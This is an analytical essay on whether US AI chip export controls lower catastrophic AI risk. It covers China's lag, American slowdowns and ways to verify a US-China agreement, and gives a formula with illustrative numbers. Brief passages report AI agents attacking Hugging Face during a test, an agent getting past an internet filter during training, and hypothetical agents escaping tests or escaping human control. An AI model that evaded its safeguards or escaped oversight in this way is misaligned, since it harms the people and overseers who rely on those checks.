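| 6 months | 1 month | 4 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | China 5 months ahead | 1 month | 2 months |

The two right-hand columns support ChinaTalk's view that a moderate slowdown wouldn't lose the lead. Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but one extra year would use up nearly the whole lead even if China depends heavily on copying, and two would put China in front in every column. Slowing down for that long while China doesn't would require the much longer lead that Anthropic hopes better chip controls would bring.

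The controls' own contribution looks modest by this measure. They have probably added two to five months to the US lead so far. If China keeps its usual pace, the United States could develop AI at half speed for four to ten months before using up that added time.

### Where the argument about copying fails

ChinaTalk may overestimate how much copying matters. If copying and learning from American work shorten China's lag by only three months instead of seven, China would be ten months behind without them. Six months of extra safety time would then leave a gap of 2.8 months instead of four, and 12 months would put China two months ahead.

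Copying could also close a larger share of the gap. When American developers stop releasing better models, Chinese developers have longer to learn from the existing ones and might match them. Copying alone can't take them further, but they would then need only a little progress of their own to pass American developers who had stopped advancing.

The most serious problem is that China can use copied abilities to develop its own. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese developers have copied most in agentic coding, where they are also closest to the Americans. Much AI research is software work, so a model that learned to code from Claude can help its developer do original research. China's homegrown progress would then speed up during an American slowdown, when the argument assumes that China would run short of things to copy. METR has found that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, so the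 worry is not just theoretical, although a country short of chips could run fewer such agents.

Release delays avoid part of this problem, because Chinese developers can't learn from a model they can't access. Suppose American developers held every model for an extra six months. If copying still closed half the distance to the newest public model, China would end up about ten months behind the best American models, instead of seven, but only four months behind the best public ones. Journalists would report that China was catching up while the real gap was growing, and politicians might respond by ending the delays.

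Release delays would also have done little to prevent the 2026 incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and another agent got past the internet filter during training. In both cases the danger came from a model that the public couldn't yet use. Longer testing before release protects against misuse by customers, but only slower development or stricter control inside the company protects against models that misbehave before release. A stock of powerful unreleased models would also tempt thieves.

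Companies would lose money under either kind of slowdown. ChinaTalk expects the American laboratories to lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese ones. A customer who can't get next year's Claude may keep using this year's rather than switch to a Chinese model.

### What would show that the restraint is real

The claim to test is that the leading American developers will together gain at least three months by slowing down by the end of 2028, and will use most of that time for safety. As a rough guess, the chance of such a slowdown is 35 per cent: 10 per cent that a law causes it first, 10 per cent that a voluntary agreement does, and 15 per cent that an incident much worse than the one at Hugging Face does. If there is a 70 per cent chance that developers then use most of the time for safety work, the claim has a probability of about 25 per cent.

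Another pause of a few weeks after a break-in should barely change the 25 per cent estimate, since it would be likely whether or not the claim is true. The same goes for more essays and open letters. A pause at a second large company that didn't follow an incident would be better evidence, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 2.5 to 1, which would raise the estimate to about 45 per cent. It should count for less if the company is late with a product and is presenting the delay as a pause. Outside evaluators could tell the difference, because they would know whether the training run was ready to start.

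A binding rule would be even stronger evidence. If Congress imposed a waiting period of 60 days or more on every frontier developer, a ratio of 8 to 1 would be fair, and the probability would rise to about 73 per cent. A rule that covered only public releases should count for much less, perhaps 1.5 to 1, because companies could keep building as fast as before.

The spring of 2027 may also show whether the lead over China affects American decisions. The November rule on remote access and the new defences against copying should both lengthen the lead. If American developers then slow down more than they did in 2026, and no new incidents explain the change, the lead probably does give them room to do so. If the lead grows to ten months and they go no slower, competition with each other is probably keeping them from slowing down, and chip controls are doing little for safety by lengthening the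 lead.

The hardest test would come if the gap narrowed during a slowdown, because companies and officials can easily support restraint while they feel safely ahead. If a Chinese model came within three or four months of the best American ones and American developers still kept to their limits, that would favour the claim by about 5 to 1. If they dropped the limits within weeks, that should count against it by about 4 to 1, because they would have given up the slowdown as soon as it began to shrink their lead.

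## Judging whether an agreement to slow down could be verified

If China slowed down too, the United States could take a year or more for safety work without losing its lead. Critics of the chip controls say that one of the controls' worst effects is losing the chance of an agreement to slow down. But neither government is likely to slow down on the strength of a promise, because a country that secretly carried on could overtake one that kept its word. The critics' argument therefore depends on whether each side could check that the other had slowed down.

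### What inspectors would have to establish

Code is easy to hide, but training a leading model takes thousands of chips for months. Most verification proposals therefore rely on tracking the chips. Inspectors would need to know how many chips exist, where they are, whether they are training models or only running finished ones, and what they are training.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at RAND, divides verification into checking the work a country declares and looking for work it doesn't declare. A country that wanted to cheat would choose whichever kind of violation inspectors were less likely to catch, so even excellent checks on declared training would achieve little if the country could hide a data centre.

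The difficulty also depends on what the agreement forbids. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Rule | What inspectors must establish | Possible in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the largest AI data centres | Known sites are idle, and no large site is hidden | Mostly, with intrusive inspections |
| Train no model on more than 100,000 chips | How many chips work together, and on what | Only roughly |
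| Test each model for dangerous abilities before wide use | The tested model is the one in use | Not reliably |
| Use AI research only to make AI safer | The purpose of the work | Perhaps never |

IFP thinks governments that want a reliable agreement today would probably have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. It warns that without better technology, an agreement to "pace" AI could turn into one to pause it. Amodei's proposed waiting period before a company uses a new model in its own research would also be hard to check, because inspectors would have to follow what one model does inside the company.

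### Counting and locating the chips

Much of the current thinking goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which compares AI chips to the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors have to know both where they are and how their owners use them. Shavit proposed that the countries that make AI chips track each one from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

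Such a registry would need little new technology, because only a few companies make the chips. IFP wants BIS to build one from the sellers' customer records. The registry's main gap would be the chips that companies have already sold. Shavit worried about hundreds of thousands of these in 2023, and there are now millions.

Location checks could keep the registry up to date. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. This can show that a chip is still near Singapore, but not which building it is in. Owners can also take chips offline, so a chip that doesn't reply may be broken, in storage or in a secret data centre.

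A registry that covers 95 per cent of advanced chips can still be too incomplete for an agreement. If there are ten million such chips, the undeclared 5 per cent would be 500,000, five times as many as a limit of 100,000 would allow. By the formula that converts compute into months, a fivefold advantage equals a lead of about seven months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or a full year if the agreement cuts that growth to fivefold.

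To get the hidden stock below a limit of 100,000, the registry would have to cover more than 99 per cent of the chips. A limit that high would not have affected Kimi K3's training, which by DePue's estimate needed the equivalent of only about 11,000 H100s. A limit of 10,000 would have affected it, but the registry would then have to cover 99.9 per cent of the chips.

The 500,000 missing chips would be less dangerous than one cluster of that size, because many would be broken, idle or scattered. A single cluster would also be hard to hide, because if each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, it would draw 700 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces. The same chips split across fifty sites of 14 megawatts each would look like ordinary data centres, though training one model across all of them would be slower.

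### Inspecting the data centres

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips and see how they are connected. The START treaties are a precedent, since Russia let Americans make random inspections of its missiles under them. Governments could begin such visits without new technology, and they could treat a refusal as a sign of cheating, as nuclear inspectors do. But a data centre can switch from serving customers to training a model within minutes, so inspectors learn what equipment is there but little about how the owner used it before the visit.

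Shavit proposes that each chip keep a log, in which its built-in software would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights held in the chip's memory. Inspectors would read the logs of a random sample of chips. If a forbidden run used 100,000 of ten million declared chips, or 1 per cent, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For the same chance of catching a run on 10,000 chips, the sample would have to be about 3,000.

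Checking declared chips could take few resources if the logs are accurate. Today's chips can report some facts about the code they run, but Baker and colleagues find unsolved technical problems and severe security risks in relying on these reports. The United States and China would have to trust logs from each other's chips, including Huawei's. Chips without secure features might need replacing.

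### Watching power and network traffic

External devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can add them to existing data centres. A power meter can help detect training, which draws more electricity than running a finished model and draws it less evenly, in large, coordinated peaks. A network tap reads the data that chips send each other, and chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips serving customers.

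According to IFP, early evidence suggests that these kinds of work may be trivial to tell apart if nobody tries to disguise them. It is an open question whether they can still be told apart when an operator does try. Reinforcement learning makes the task harder even without deliberate disguise, because a model attempting practice problems looks much like one answering customers' questions.

Measurement error can also hide cheating. If meters at data centres with a million chips are accurate to within 10 per cent, a training run on 100,000 chips could go undetected.

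False alarms make meters more useful for choosing which data centres to inspect than for proving a violation. Suppose a meter flags 95 per cent of data centres doing forbidden runs and 2 per cent of those that aren't. If one data centre in 1,000 were doing a forbidden run, there would be about 21 alarms, 20 of them false. A government could hardly accuse anyone on that basis, but it could send inspectors to 21 sites instead of 1,000.

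### Re-running samples of declared training

To show what its chips were training, a developer could keep the training data, the settings and a series of snapshots of the model. Inspectors would pick two successive snapshots at random, repeat the segment of training between them, and check whether the result matched the later snapshot. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the segments, inspectors who repeated 100 segments chosen at random would have a more than 99 per cent chance of catching at least one falsified segment.

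The snapshots and data are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so the re-running would have to happen on a small cluster that both sides had secured against theft. Baker and colleagues say such clusters still have to be built. Researchers also need better tests to catch data and code that a cheat has designed to pass a partial check.

The main gap is that a perfect match proves only that the declared training took place. A developer could run a second, secret project on the same chips. To rule that out, inspectors would have to add up all the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done, which brings back the measurement error.

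IFP proposes to test these methods together in a fully verifiable data centre. A consortium of government and industry would first build small clusters for experiments, then hold a contest. Teams would sign mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected or for catching others who break them. Intelligence services would attack the finished data centre to find its weaknesses. This is a sensible way to find out what works, but it is still only a proposal. IFP counts barely 50 people working on the technical side of AI verification.

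### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Verification methods that rely on people are the closest to ready. A large secret project needs engineers, suppliers and managers, and any of them might talk. If 500 people know about it and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. If only 50 people know, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Inspectors could also interview staff and compare their accounts. But a government can choose loyal people for a secret project, and a Chinese engineer who reported one to foreigners would take an enormous risk.

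If governments made an agreement before the technical methods for verifying it were ready, intelligence agencies would probably have to do much of the checking, according to IFP. They could use spies and satellites to look for heat from hidden data centres and follow chips through the supply chain without the other side's permission. But an agency often can't show its evidence without exposing its source, so other countries may not believe the accusation.

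Several weak detection methods can be fairly strong in combination. Three independent methods that each have a 40 per cent chance of exposing a hidden project within a year would have a 78 per cent chance of exposing it between them. The chance would be lower if the methods shared a weakness, such as reliance on an incomplete registry to decide where inspectors and satellites should look. Exposure after a year might be too late, because a training run takes only months and the finished weights are easy to copy.

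The two governments could probably verify an outright stop at the largest known sites now, if they let inspectors in. They can't yet verify a limit on training that lets the same data centres keep serving customers. A country willing to cheat could probably hide 100,000 chips from any existing verification system.

### How the controls change the count

The controls help verification by keeping most of the chip supply with a few companies that must follow US rules. The November rule gives sellers a reason to find out who uses large data centres abroad, and the Chip Security Act would add location checks to new chips. IFP argues that tighter controls on chipmaking machines would leave American companies making virtually all AI chips, so a registry of their sales would be nearly complete.

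But the controls also lead to chips that no registry covers. ChinaTalk's low and high estimates of China's smuggled chips differ by more than a million H100-equivalents, which is over ten times the limit in the example. Huawei's production adds more. IFP's ratios imply that Huawei will make between 150,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, which is also above the limit.

For verification, the number of unrecorded chips matters more than the total. Suppose that without export controls China would have bought ten million chips openly, of which 3 per cent, or 300,000, would have been unrecorded. Suppose that with the controls it has five million, of which 15 per cent, or 750,000, are unrecorded. The controls would then have halved China's compute but more than doubled the number of chips that inspectors can't trace. The percentages are invented, but it is plausible that controls raise the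 unrecorded share, because smugglers destroy or falsify the records that inspectors would need.

Diverting chips to a secret project is a bigger sacrifice for a country that has fewer of them. If a country has five million chips and diverts 500,000, it takes a tenth of its computing power away from companies that are already short of it.

Chinese chip factories are easier to monitor than smugglers if Beijing cooperates. SMIC makes most of Huawei's AI chips in a small number of large plants. Inspectors could estimate output by counting the wafers that go in, though they would also need to know what share of the finished chips work. The critics are right that self-sufficiency makes it harder to monitor China without its consent, but an agreement that included factory inspections would remove much of that difficulty.

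Lifting the controls now would not bring the smuggled chips back into the records. Shavit expected old chips to matter less as new ones got faster, but that would happen more slowly under an agreement, because an old hidden cluster would remain relatively large if both countries stopped building bigger ones.

### Trading the controls for inspections

Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for verification. Shavit suggested in 2023 that if the two governments could agree on acceptable uses of chips and verify compliance, they might reverse the restrictions. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that checks on how buyers use their chips could replace bans on whole countries. IFP, which wants tighter controls, expects a longer American lead to give Washington more leverage in negotiations.

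Lifting the export controls in exchange for a real agreement would sacrifice little compared with what the agreement could achieve. The controls have probably added two to five months to the American lead, so lifting them entirely would eventually shrink it by about that much. A joint slowdown of a year would give safety researchers 12 more months without reducing the lead, as long as both sides kept to it.

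*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, gives three reasons to doubt that chips are a lasting chokepoint: smuggling is profitable, developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing, and the benefits of AI increasingly depend on how widely people use it. If that is right, Beijing would concede less each year in exchange for American chips.

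Better algorithms would weaken the agreement too. IFP estimates that training may be getting at least ten times more efficient every year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips this year would take 10,000 next year. The limit would have to fall just as fast, and the registry would have to be ten times as accurate to enforce it.

Beijing's recent behaviour partly supports the think tank's doubts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reports a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), so offering more H200s would gain little. Offering Blackwell chips or chipmaking machines might gain more. The large applications from ByteDance and Alibaba show that China's companies still want foreign computing power, even if its leaders want independence.

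A larger problem is that Beijing may not be able to rely on an American promise. Chatham House calls Washington's recent policy on chips inconsistent, and the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block licences that a president had promised. Writing the controls into law makes it harder for lobbyists to undo them, but it also limits a president's ability to relax them as part of a deal.

Renting advanced chips to Chinese companies might suit both sides better than selling them. The chips could stay in a third country, in data centres that both governments inspect. If Beijing broke the agreement, the host country could cut off access, which it couldn't do with chips in Inner Mongolia. But the November rule restricts this kind of access. Granting licences on condition of inspection, instead of usually refusing them, could turn the rule into a bargaining tool. However, Bessent doesn't expect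 policy on Nvidia's exports to change, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a regular US-China dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The White House said the dialogue would next meet by November.

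According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the agenda Bessent described on 10 November was for the two sides to share methods of testing models and set up the direct alert channel. Both would be useful, but neither requires one side to check the other's claims, and Bessent didn't mention limits on development. IFP wants the two sides to use the same dialogue to discuss which verification technologies each would accept, and whether the two governments or a third party would do the checking.

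Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The American broadcaster VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included this. In Xinhua's account, carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, which is broader and vaguer than the agreement Bessent described.

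Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be very hard because a satellite can photograph a missile launcher but can't show whether a person or a program gave the order to fire. The understanding may still reduce the risk of an accident if both armies wanted a human in charge anyway, but it provides no practice in checking compliance.

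Trump's position is unclear. He told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulations, but in Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". An agreement that put inspectors in American data centres would require him, or a successor, to accept something very close to such regulation.

There has been no public report of a separate session of the dialogue since September. This is only weak evidence that the dialogue has stalled, because officials may regard the Shenzhen meeting as the promised session, or their experts may have met in private.

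Trump and Xi could next meet at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). In July, unnamed sources described the summit as a good backdrop for another meeting between them (Patrick, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, 2026). The State Department said on 12 November that Xi would attend, but Beijing had not confirmed this by 20 November (Diario Las Américas, *Cumbre del G20 en Doral*). On 4 December, Trump said only that China would be represented (Илюхин, *США ждут Россию и Китай на саммите G20 в Майами*, 2026, in the Russian state outlet Vesti).

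### Signs that a verifiable agreement is getting closer

As a rough guess, there is a 5 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 the United States and China will have a working agreement to limit AI development, with checks that would probably expose a large secret project within a year. This is the product of two guesses, a 20 per cent chance that both governments will want such a limit by then and perhaps a 25 per cent chance that, if they do, the checks will be good enough.

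| Observation | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Each side lets the other's inspectors into a large AI data centre | 10 | 34% |
| The two governments exchange lists of their largest AI data centres | 6 | 24% |
| A session of the dialogue has verification on its agenda | 3 | 14% |
| Trump and Xi repeat at the G20 that humans must control AI | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| No session of the dialogue takes place by mid-2027 | 1/2 | 2.6% |

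The top two deserve high ratios because a government that only wanted good publicity probably wouldn't reveal where its computing power is. Both sides could make a pledge in Miami without giving anything up.

If Chinese AI agents escaped from a test and Beijing reported it through the incident channel before anyone in the United States had noticed, that would show that Beijing will share embarrassing facts. Tripling the odds would be fair, as it would be for a similar American report to Beijing. If one side learned of such an escape from the news, without a report through the channel, the odds should fall by about half.

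Technical progress should change only the 25 per cent figure. If IFP's verifiable data centre were built and professional attackers failed to fool it, that figure might rise to 40 per cent, and the overall estimate to 8 per cent. A success against friendly testers in a small cluster should raise it much less, because a state would try harder to fool the system.

Where the rented chips go after February 2027 will show how the controls are affecting verification. If the chips that Chinese companies lose in Malaysia reappear in data centres with known customers, the November rule will have made the count of chips more complete. If many of them disappear from the records, the rule will have led people to smuggle chips that inspectors could otherwise have found.

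## Combining the answers into a verdict

Someone who has answered all nine questions still has to weigh a longer lead against a worse race and a lost chance of agreement. A simple formula puts all three in the same unit, percentage points of catastrophic risk:

V = w·k·s·r − q·h − v·d·g

V is how much the controls lower the chance of an AI catastrophe, such as AI systems permanently escaping human control. If V is negative, the controls make a catastrophe more likely. The term w·k·s·r is the benefit of a lead that developers use for safety, q·h is the harm from a worse race, and v·d·g is the harm from losing an agreement.

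The table shows what two imaginary readers might put into the formula. All their numbers are made up, including the values for w, which come from the earlier example about AGI dates.

| Input | Meaning | Question that bears on it | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | Chance that AGI arrives while the controls bind | When AGI arrives | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| k | Chance that enough of the lead survives | Copying and theft | 0.6 | 0.4 |
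| s | Chance that the United States spends the lead on safety | American restraint | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| r | Risk that this removes, in points | Compute denied, and the lead it creates | 10 | 10 |
| q | Chance that the controls worsen Chinese racing or centralisation | Racing, and a national project | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| h | Harm if they do, in points | The same | 3 | 3 |
| v | Chance of a verifiable agreement without the controls | Verification | 0.1 | 0.3 |
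| d | Share of that chance the controls destroy (negative if they add leverage) | Verification | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| g | Risk that an agreement would remove, in points | Verification | 20 | 20 |

For Reader A, the benefit is 0.54 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 10, or 1.62 points. Subtracting 0.6 points for the race and 0.4 for the lost chance of agreement gives a V of +0.62. For Reader B, the benefit is only 0.17 points and the same two harms are 1.2 and 2.4, so V is −3.43. The readers assume the same size for each benefit and harm and differ only on how likely each one is. About half of the difference between their results comes from the lost chance of agreement.

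### Which inputs decide the sign

Reader A's support for the controls is fragile. The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, for V to reach zero.

| Input | Reader A's value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| w | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| k | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| s | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| r | 10 | 6.2 |
| q | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| v | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| d | 0.2 | 0.51 |

If Reader A changed only s, to Reader B's value of 0.15, the result would fall to −0.51. Two people who agree about China, chips and AGI dates can therefore reach opposite verdicts because one of them doesn't trust American companies to slow down. The rough estimate of 25 per cent for a slowdown that developers use mostly for safety is below Reader A's break-even of 31 per cent. However, that estimate runs only to the end of 2028 and doesn't assume that the lead survives. A slowdown would be more likely if it did.

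Reader B's opposition is much harder to reverse. Even if American developers were certain to use the lead for safety work, Reader B's result would still be −2.48. Only the input d could change the sign by itself. Reader B would have reason to support the controls if they made an agreement at least 17 per cent more likely.

Leverage matters to Reader A as well, since changing d from 0.2 to −0.2 raises the result from +0.62 to +1.42. A little evidence suggests that the controls give Washington leverage. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing needs to stop a spiral of new export controls, and a government in that position may offer something in return. But she was talking about trade diplomacy, and she didn't suggest that Beijing would accept inspectors in its data centres. China's Commerce Ministry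 has also threatened countermeasures.

The values for r and g are the hardest to check, because nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety work removes. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures by how much time there is for such work. In Plan A, a strong international agreement allows ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years, and in Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. Plan D is close to today's world, with a small team inside each company working on safety. According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greenblatt tentatively estimates the risk of AI takeover at about 45 per cent under Plan D and 7 per cent under Plan A. The difference is 38 points, so 20 points for a less ambitious agreement is not absurd.

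The value of r should cover only the months that the controls add, because the United States would have some lead without them. The controls have probably added two to five months so far. If each month of safety work removes two points of risk, r would be between 4 and 10. Reader A uses 10. With an r of 4, Reader A's result falls to −0.35, so uncertainty about the size of the lead is enough to change the verdict.

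### What the formula leaves out

V covers only catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* also argues that democracies, not authoritarian governments, should shape the rules and norms for AI. A reader who agrees has a reason to favour the controls even if V is slightly negative.

There is also no term for what happens to the chips that China can't get. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on remote access might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion. Colette Kress of Nvidia expects no effect on total revenue because so many other customers are waiting, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If she is right, American developers will probably buy some of those chips. That would lengthen their lead but could also bring AGI sooner and leave less time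 to make it safe.

The controls can also reduce risk in ways that don't depend on American developers slowing down. For example, a country with fewer chips can run fewer AI agents for hacking. Reader A's 1.62 points may therefore understate the benefit.

### Why multiplying separate guesses misleads

Each probability in a chain should assume that the earlier steps have happened. So k should be the chance that the lead survives if AGI arrives while the controls bind, and s the chance that developers use the lead for safety if AGI arrives in that period and the lead survives. Readers can easily put in a general impression of each by mistake.

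In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each. That implied a chance of less than 2 per cent overall, and of 25 per cent once Trump had passed four stages. At that point, prediction markets put his chance at 74 per cent. A candidate who gets through four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so he is also more likely to get through the last two.

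Copying and theft create a similar link between k and s. If China has stolen the best American model, slowing down becomes dangerous, so American developers will be less willing to do it. Suppose Reader A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that developers will use a surviving lead for safety, and a 20 per cent chance that they will slow down if the lead is gone. With k at 0.6, the average is 50 per cent, the value in the table. But the formula should use the 70 per cent, which raises V from +0.62 to +1.27.

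The formula also counts a lost lead as worth nothing, but a slowdown after an undetected theft would do harm.

Early AGI could lower s, because Congress would have less time to pass a law that slows all the companies together. If Reader A put s at 35 per cent when AGI arrives while the controls bind and 68 per cent otherwise, the average would again be 50 per cent, but V would be only +0.13. The same average s is therefore consistent with values of V from +0.13 to +1.27, depending on what American restraint is linked to.

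Early AGI also leaves less time to negotiate. Suppose that, without the controls, the chance of an agreement is 5 per cent if AGI arrives while they would bind and 16 per cent if it doesn't, which averages about 10 per cent. Reader A's result is then +2.2 in the first case and −1.24 in the second. The average is still +0.62, because the formula adds w and v in separate terms. But a reader who gets strong evidence of early AGI should both raise w and lower v, and both changes favour the controls.

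Whether China is already racing also affects several inputs. If it is, q and v should both be low. A reader who is sure that China is racing but gives an agreement a 30 per cent chance may hold inconsistent beliefs.

The number of steps can also bias the result. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith multiplies the chances of several steps toward an AI catastrophe. He notes that people may hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the final probability. In the formula for V, the benefit depends on three chances and the race on only one. A reader with no opinion who entered 0.5 for w, k, s, q, v and d, and kept the same values for r, h and g, would get −5.25, which looks like a strong verdict against the controls but contains no information about them.

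Carlsmith tested his estimate by restating the argument with fewer steps. Reader A could similarly estimate directly how likely it is that the controls will add time before AGI and that developers will use that time for safety. Reader A's three guesses imply 16 per cent. If the direct estimate is 30 per cent, at least one of the guesses probably needs to change. The direct estimate isn't necessarily better, though, because a vivid story can make it easy to overlook how many things have to go right.

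### Tighten, hold or trade away

In practice, the choice is whether to tighten the controls, keep them as they are, or give them up in exchange for something. Each answer that goes into the verdict should therefore be an estimate of the effect of the next policy change.

People often argue about AI policy this way. On the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler asked whether lifting part of the controls was good or bad for humanity, which is a narrower question than whether the controls as a whole are good. Astral Codex Ten applies similar reasoning to safety rules. It starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the rules most campaigners want would set America back by only 1 or 2 per cent in the race with China.

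The next table compares three changes with keeping the controls as they are. Tightening here means enforcing the November rule so strictly that all large-scale renting ends. That would add about 1.3 months to the American lead, which would remove 2.6 points of risk at two points a month. Reader A puts the chance that tightening worsens Chinese racing at 5 per cent, and Reader B puts it at 10 per cent. Reader A puts the remaining chance of an agreement at 8 per cent and Reader B at 18 per cent, and both think tightening would cut that chance by a tenth. Their estimates for an agreement are higher than the earlier 5 per cent because that figure only covers the period to the end of 2028.

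In this example, lifting the controls gives up their whole benefit, undoes none of the damage from racing, and restores a quarter of the lost chance of an agreement. In practice, some of the existing lead would last for a while. In the last row, Washington gives up the controls in exchange for an agreement that has a 10 per cent chance of working.

| Change from present policy | Reader A | Reader B |
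|---|---|---|
| Tighten the controls | +0.11 | −0.62 |
| Lift them without conditions | −1.52 | +0.43 |
| Trade them for an agreement | +0.38 | +1.83 |

Reader A supports the controls but should trade them for any agreement with more than an 8 per cent chance of working. Reader B thinks the controls have done great harm but would gain much less from lifting them now than −3.43 suggests, because most of that harm would remain. If lifting them restored less than 7 per cent of the lost chance of an agreement, Reader B should prefer to keep them. Both readers would do better to trade the controls than to lift them for nothing in return.

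Licensing more H200s would hardly matter to either reader, because Beijing has withheld approval for large imports of the chip, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. New bans on chipmaking machines would not matter until the 2030s.

A deal on chip controls is unlikely to come first. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade is easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that both governments may want to start with something easy. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. The Vanguard USA reports that the public has 60 days to comment on the November rule, or until about 18 January, so Washington could still tighten or loosen the rule.

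The US could also publicly promise to end the controls if China accepts a verifiable agreement, much as Western governments tied sanctions on Russia to its war in Ukraine. If China trusted the promise, the controls would give the US more leverage, and d might become negative.

### What would move the verdict

For each question, the table lists the observation that would tell a reader most about V. The last column shows how that observation should change V for the controls as a whole.

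| Question | Most informative observation | When | Effect on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much compute do the controls deny China? | Officials approve most licences for data centres that already serve Chinese companies | By 17 February 2027 | Down, because r falls |
| Would AGI arrive while the controls bind? | Outside evaluators find that AI has doubled the pace of research at a second American company | During 2027 | Up, because w rises and v falls |
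| How long is the lead, and how much rests on chips? | No Chinese model has reached 161 on Epoch AI's index | 18 June 2027 | Up, because r rises |
| How much does China gain by copying? | The gap reaches ten months, and DeepSeek has slipped as far as Moonshot and Alibaba | Mid-2027 | Up, because k rises if the defences hold |
| How likely is theft? | An American model's starting numbers turn up in a Chinese open-weight model | Any time | Down, because k and s fall |
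| Is China racing? | Beijing orders leading developers to keep new models and methods secret | By the end of 2027 | Usually up, because q and v fall |
| Does scarcity lead to a national project? | Beijing pools chips within months of several failed training runs | After February 2027 | Down, because q rises |
| Would the United States spend its lead on safety? | Congress makes every frontier developer wait at least 60 days before using a new model in its research | From January 2027 | Up, because s rises |
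| Could the parties verify an agreement? | Each side lets the other's inspectors into a large AI data centre | By the end of 2028 | Up or down, depending on d |

How a secrecy order should change q depends on what caused the order. If Beijing issued it soon after a new American restriction and mentioned no security incident, the restriction may have provoked it, and q should rise instead of fall.

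Inspections would make an agreement more likely, but they could support either view of the controls. If inspections began while the controls were still in force, the controls clearly hadn't ruled out cooperation, and d should fall. It might even become negative if Beijing had agreed to inspections in return for a promise to relax the controls. If Beijing agreed only after Washington had lifted the controls, that would suggest they had hindered cooperation.

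The same news can change V much more for one reader than for the other. A 60-day waiting period, at the earlier likelihood ratio of 8 to 1, would raise Reader A's s from 50 to 89 per cent and V from +0.62 to +1.88. Reader B's s would rise more, from 15 to 59 per cent, but V would rise only from −3.43 to −2.94. Reader B would learn more from inspections under the existing controls. If inspections lowered d from 0.4 to −0.2, Reader B's V would be +0.17 with every other input unchanged.
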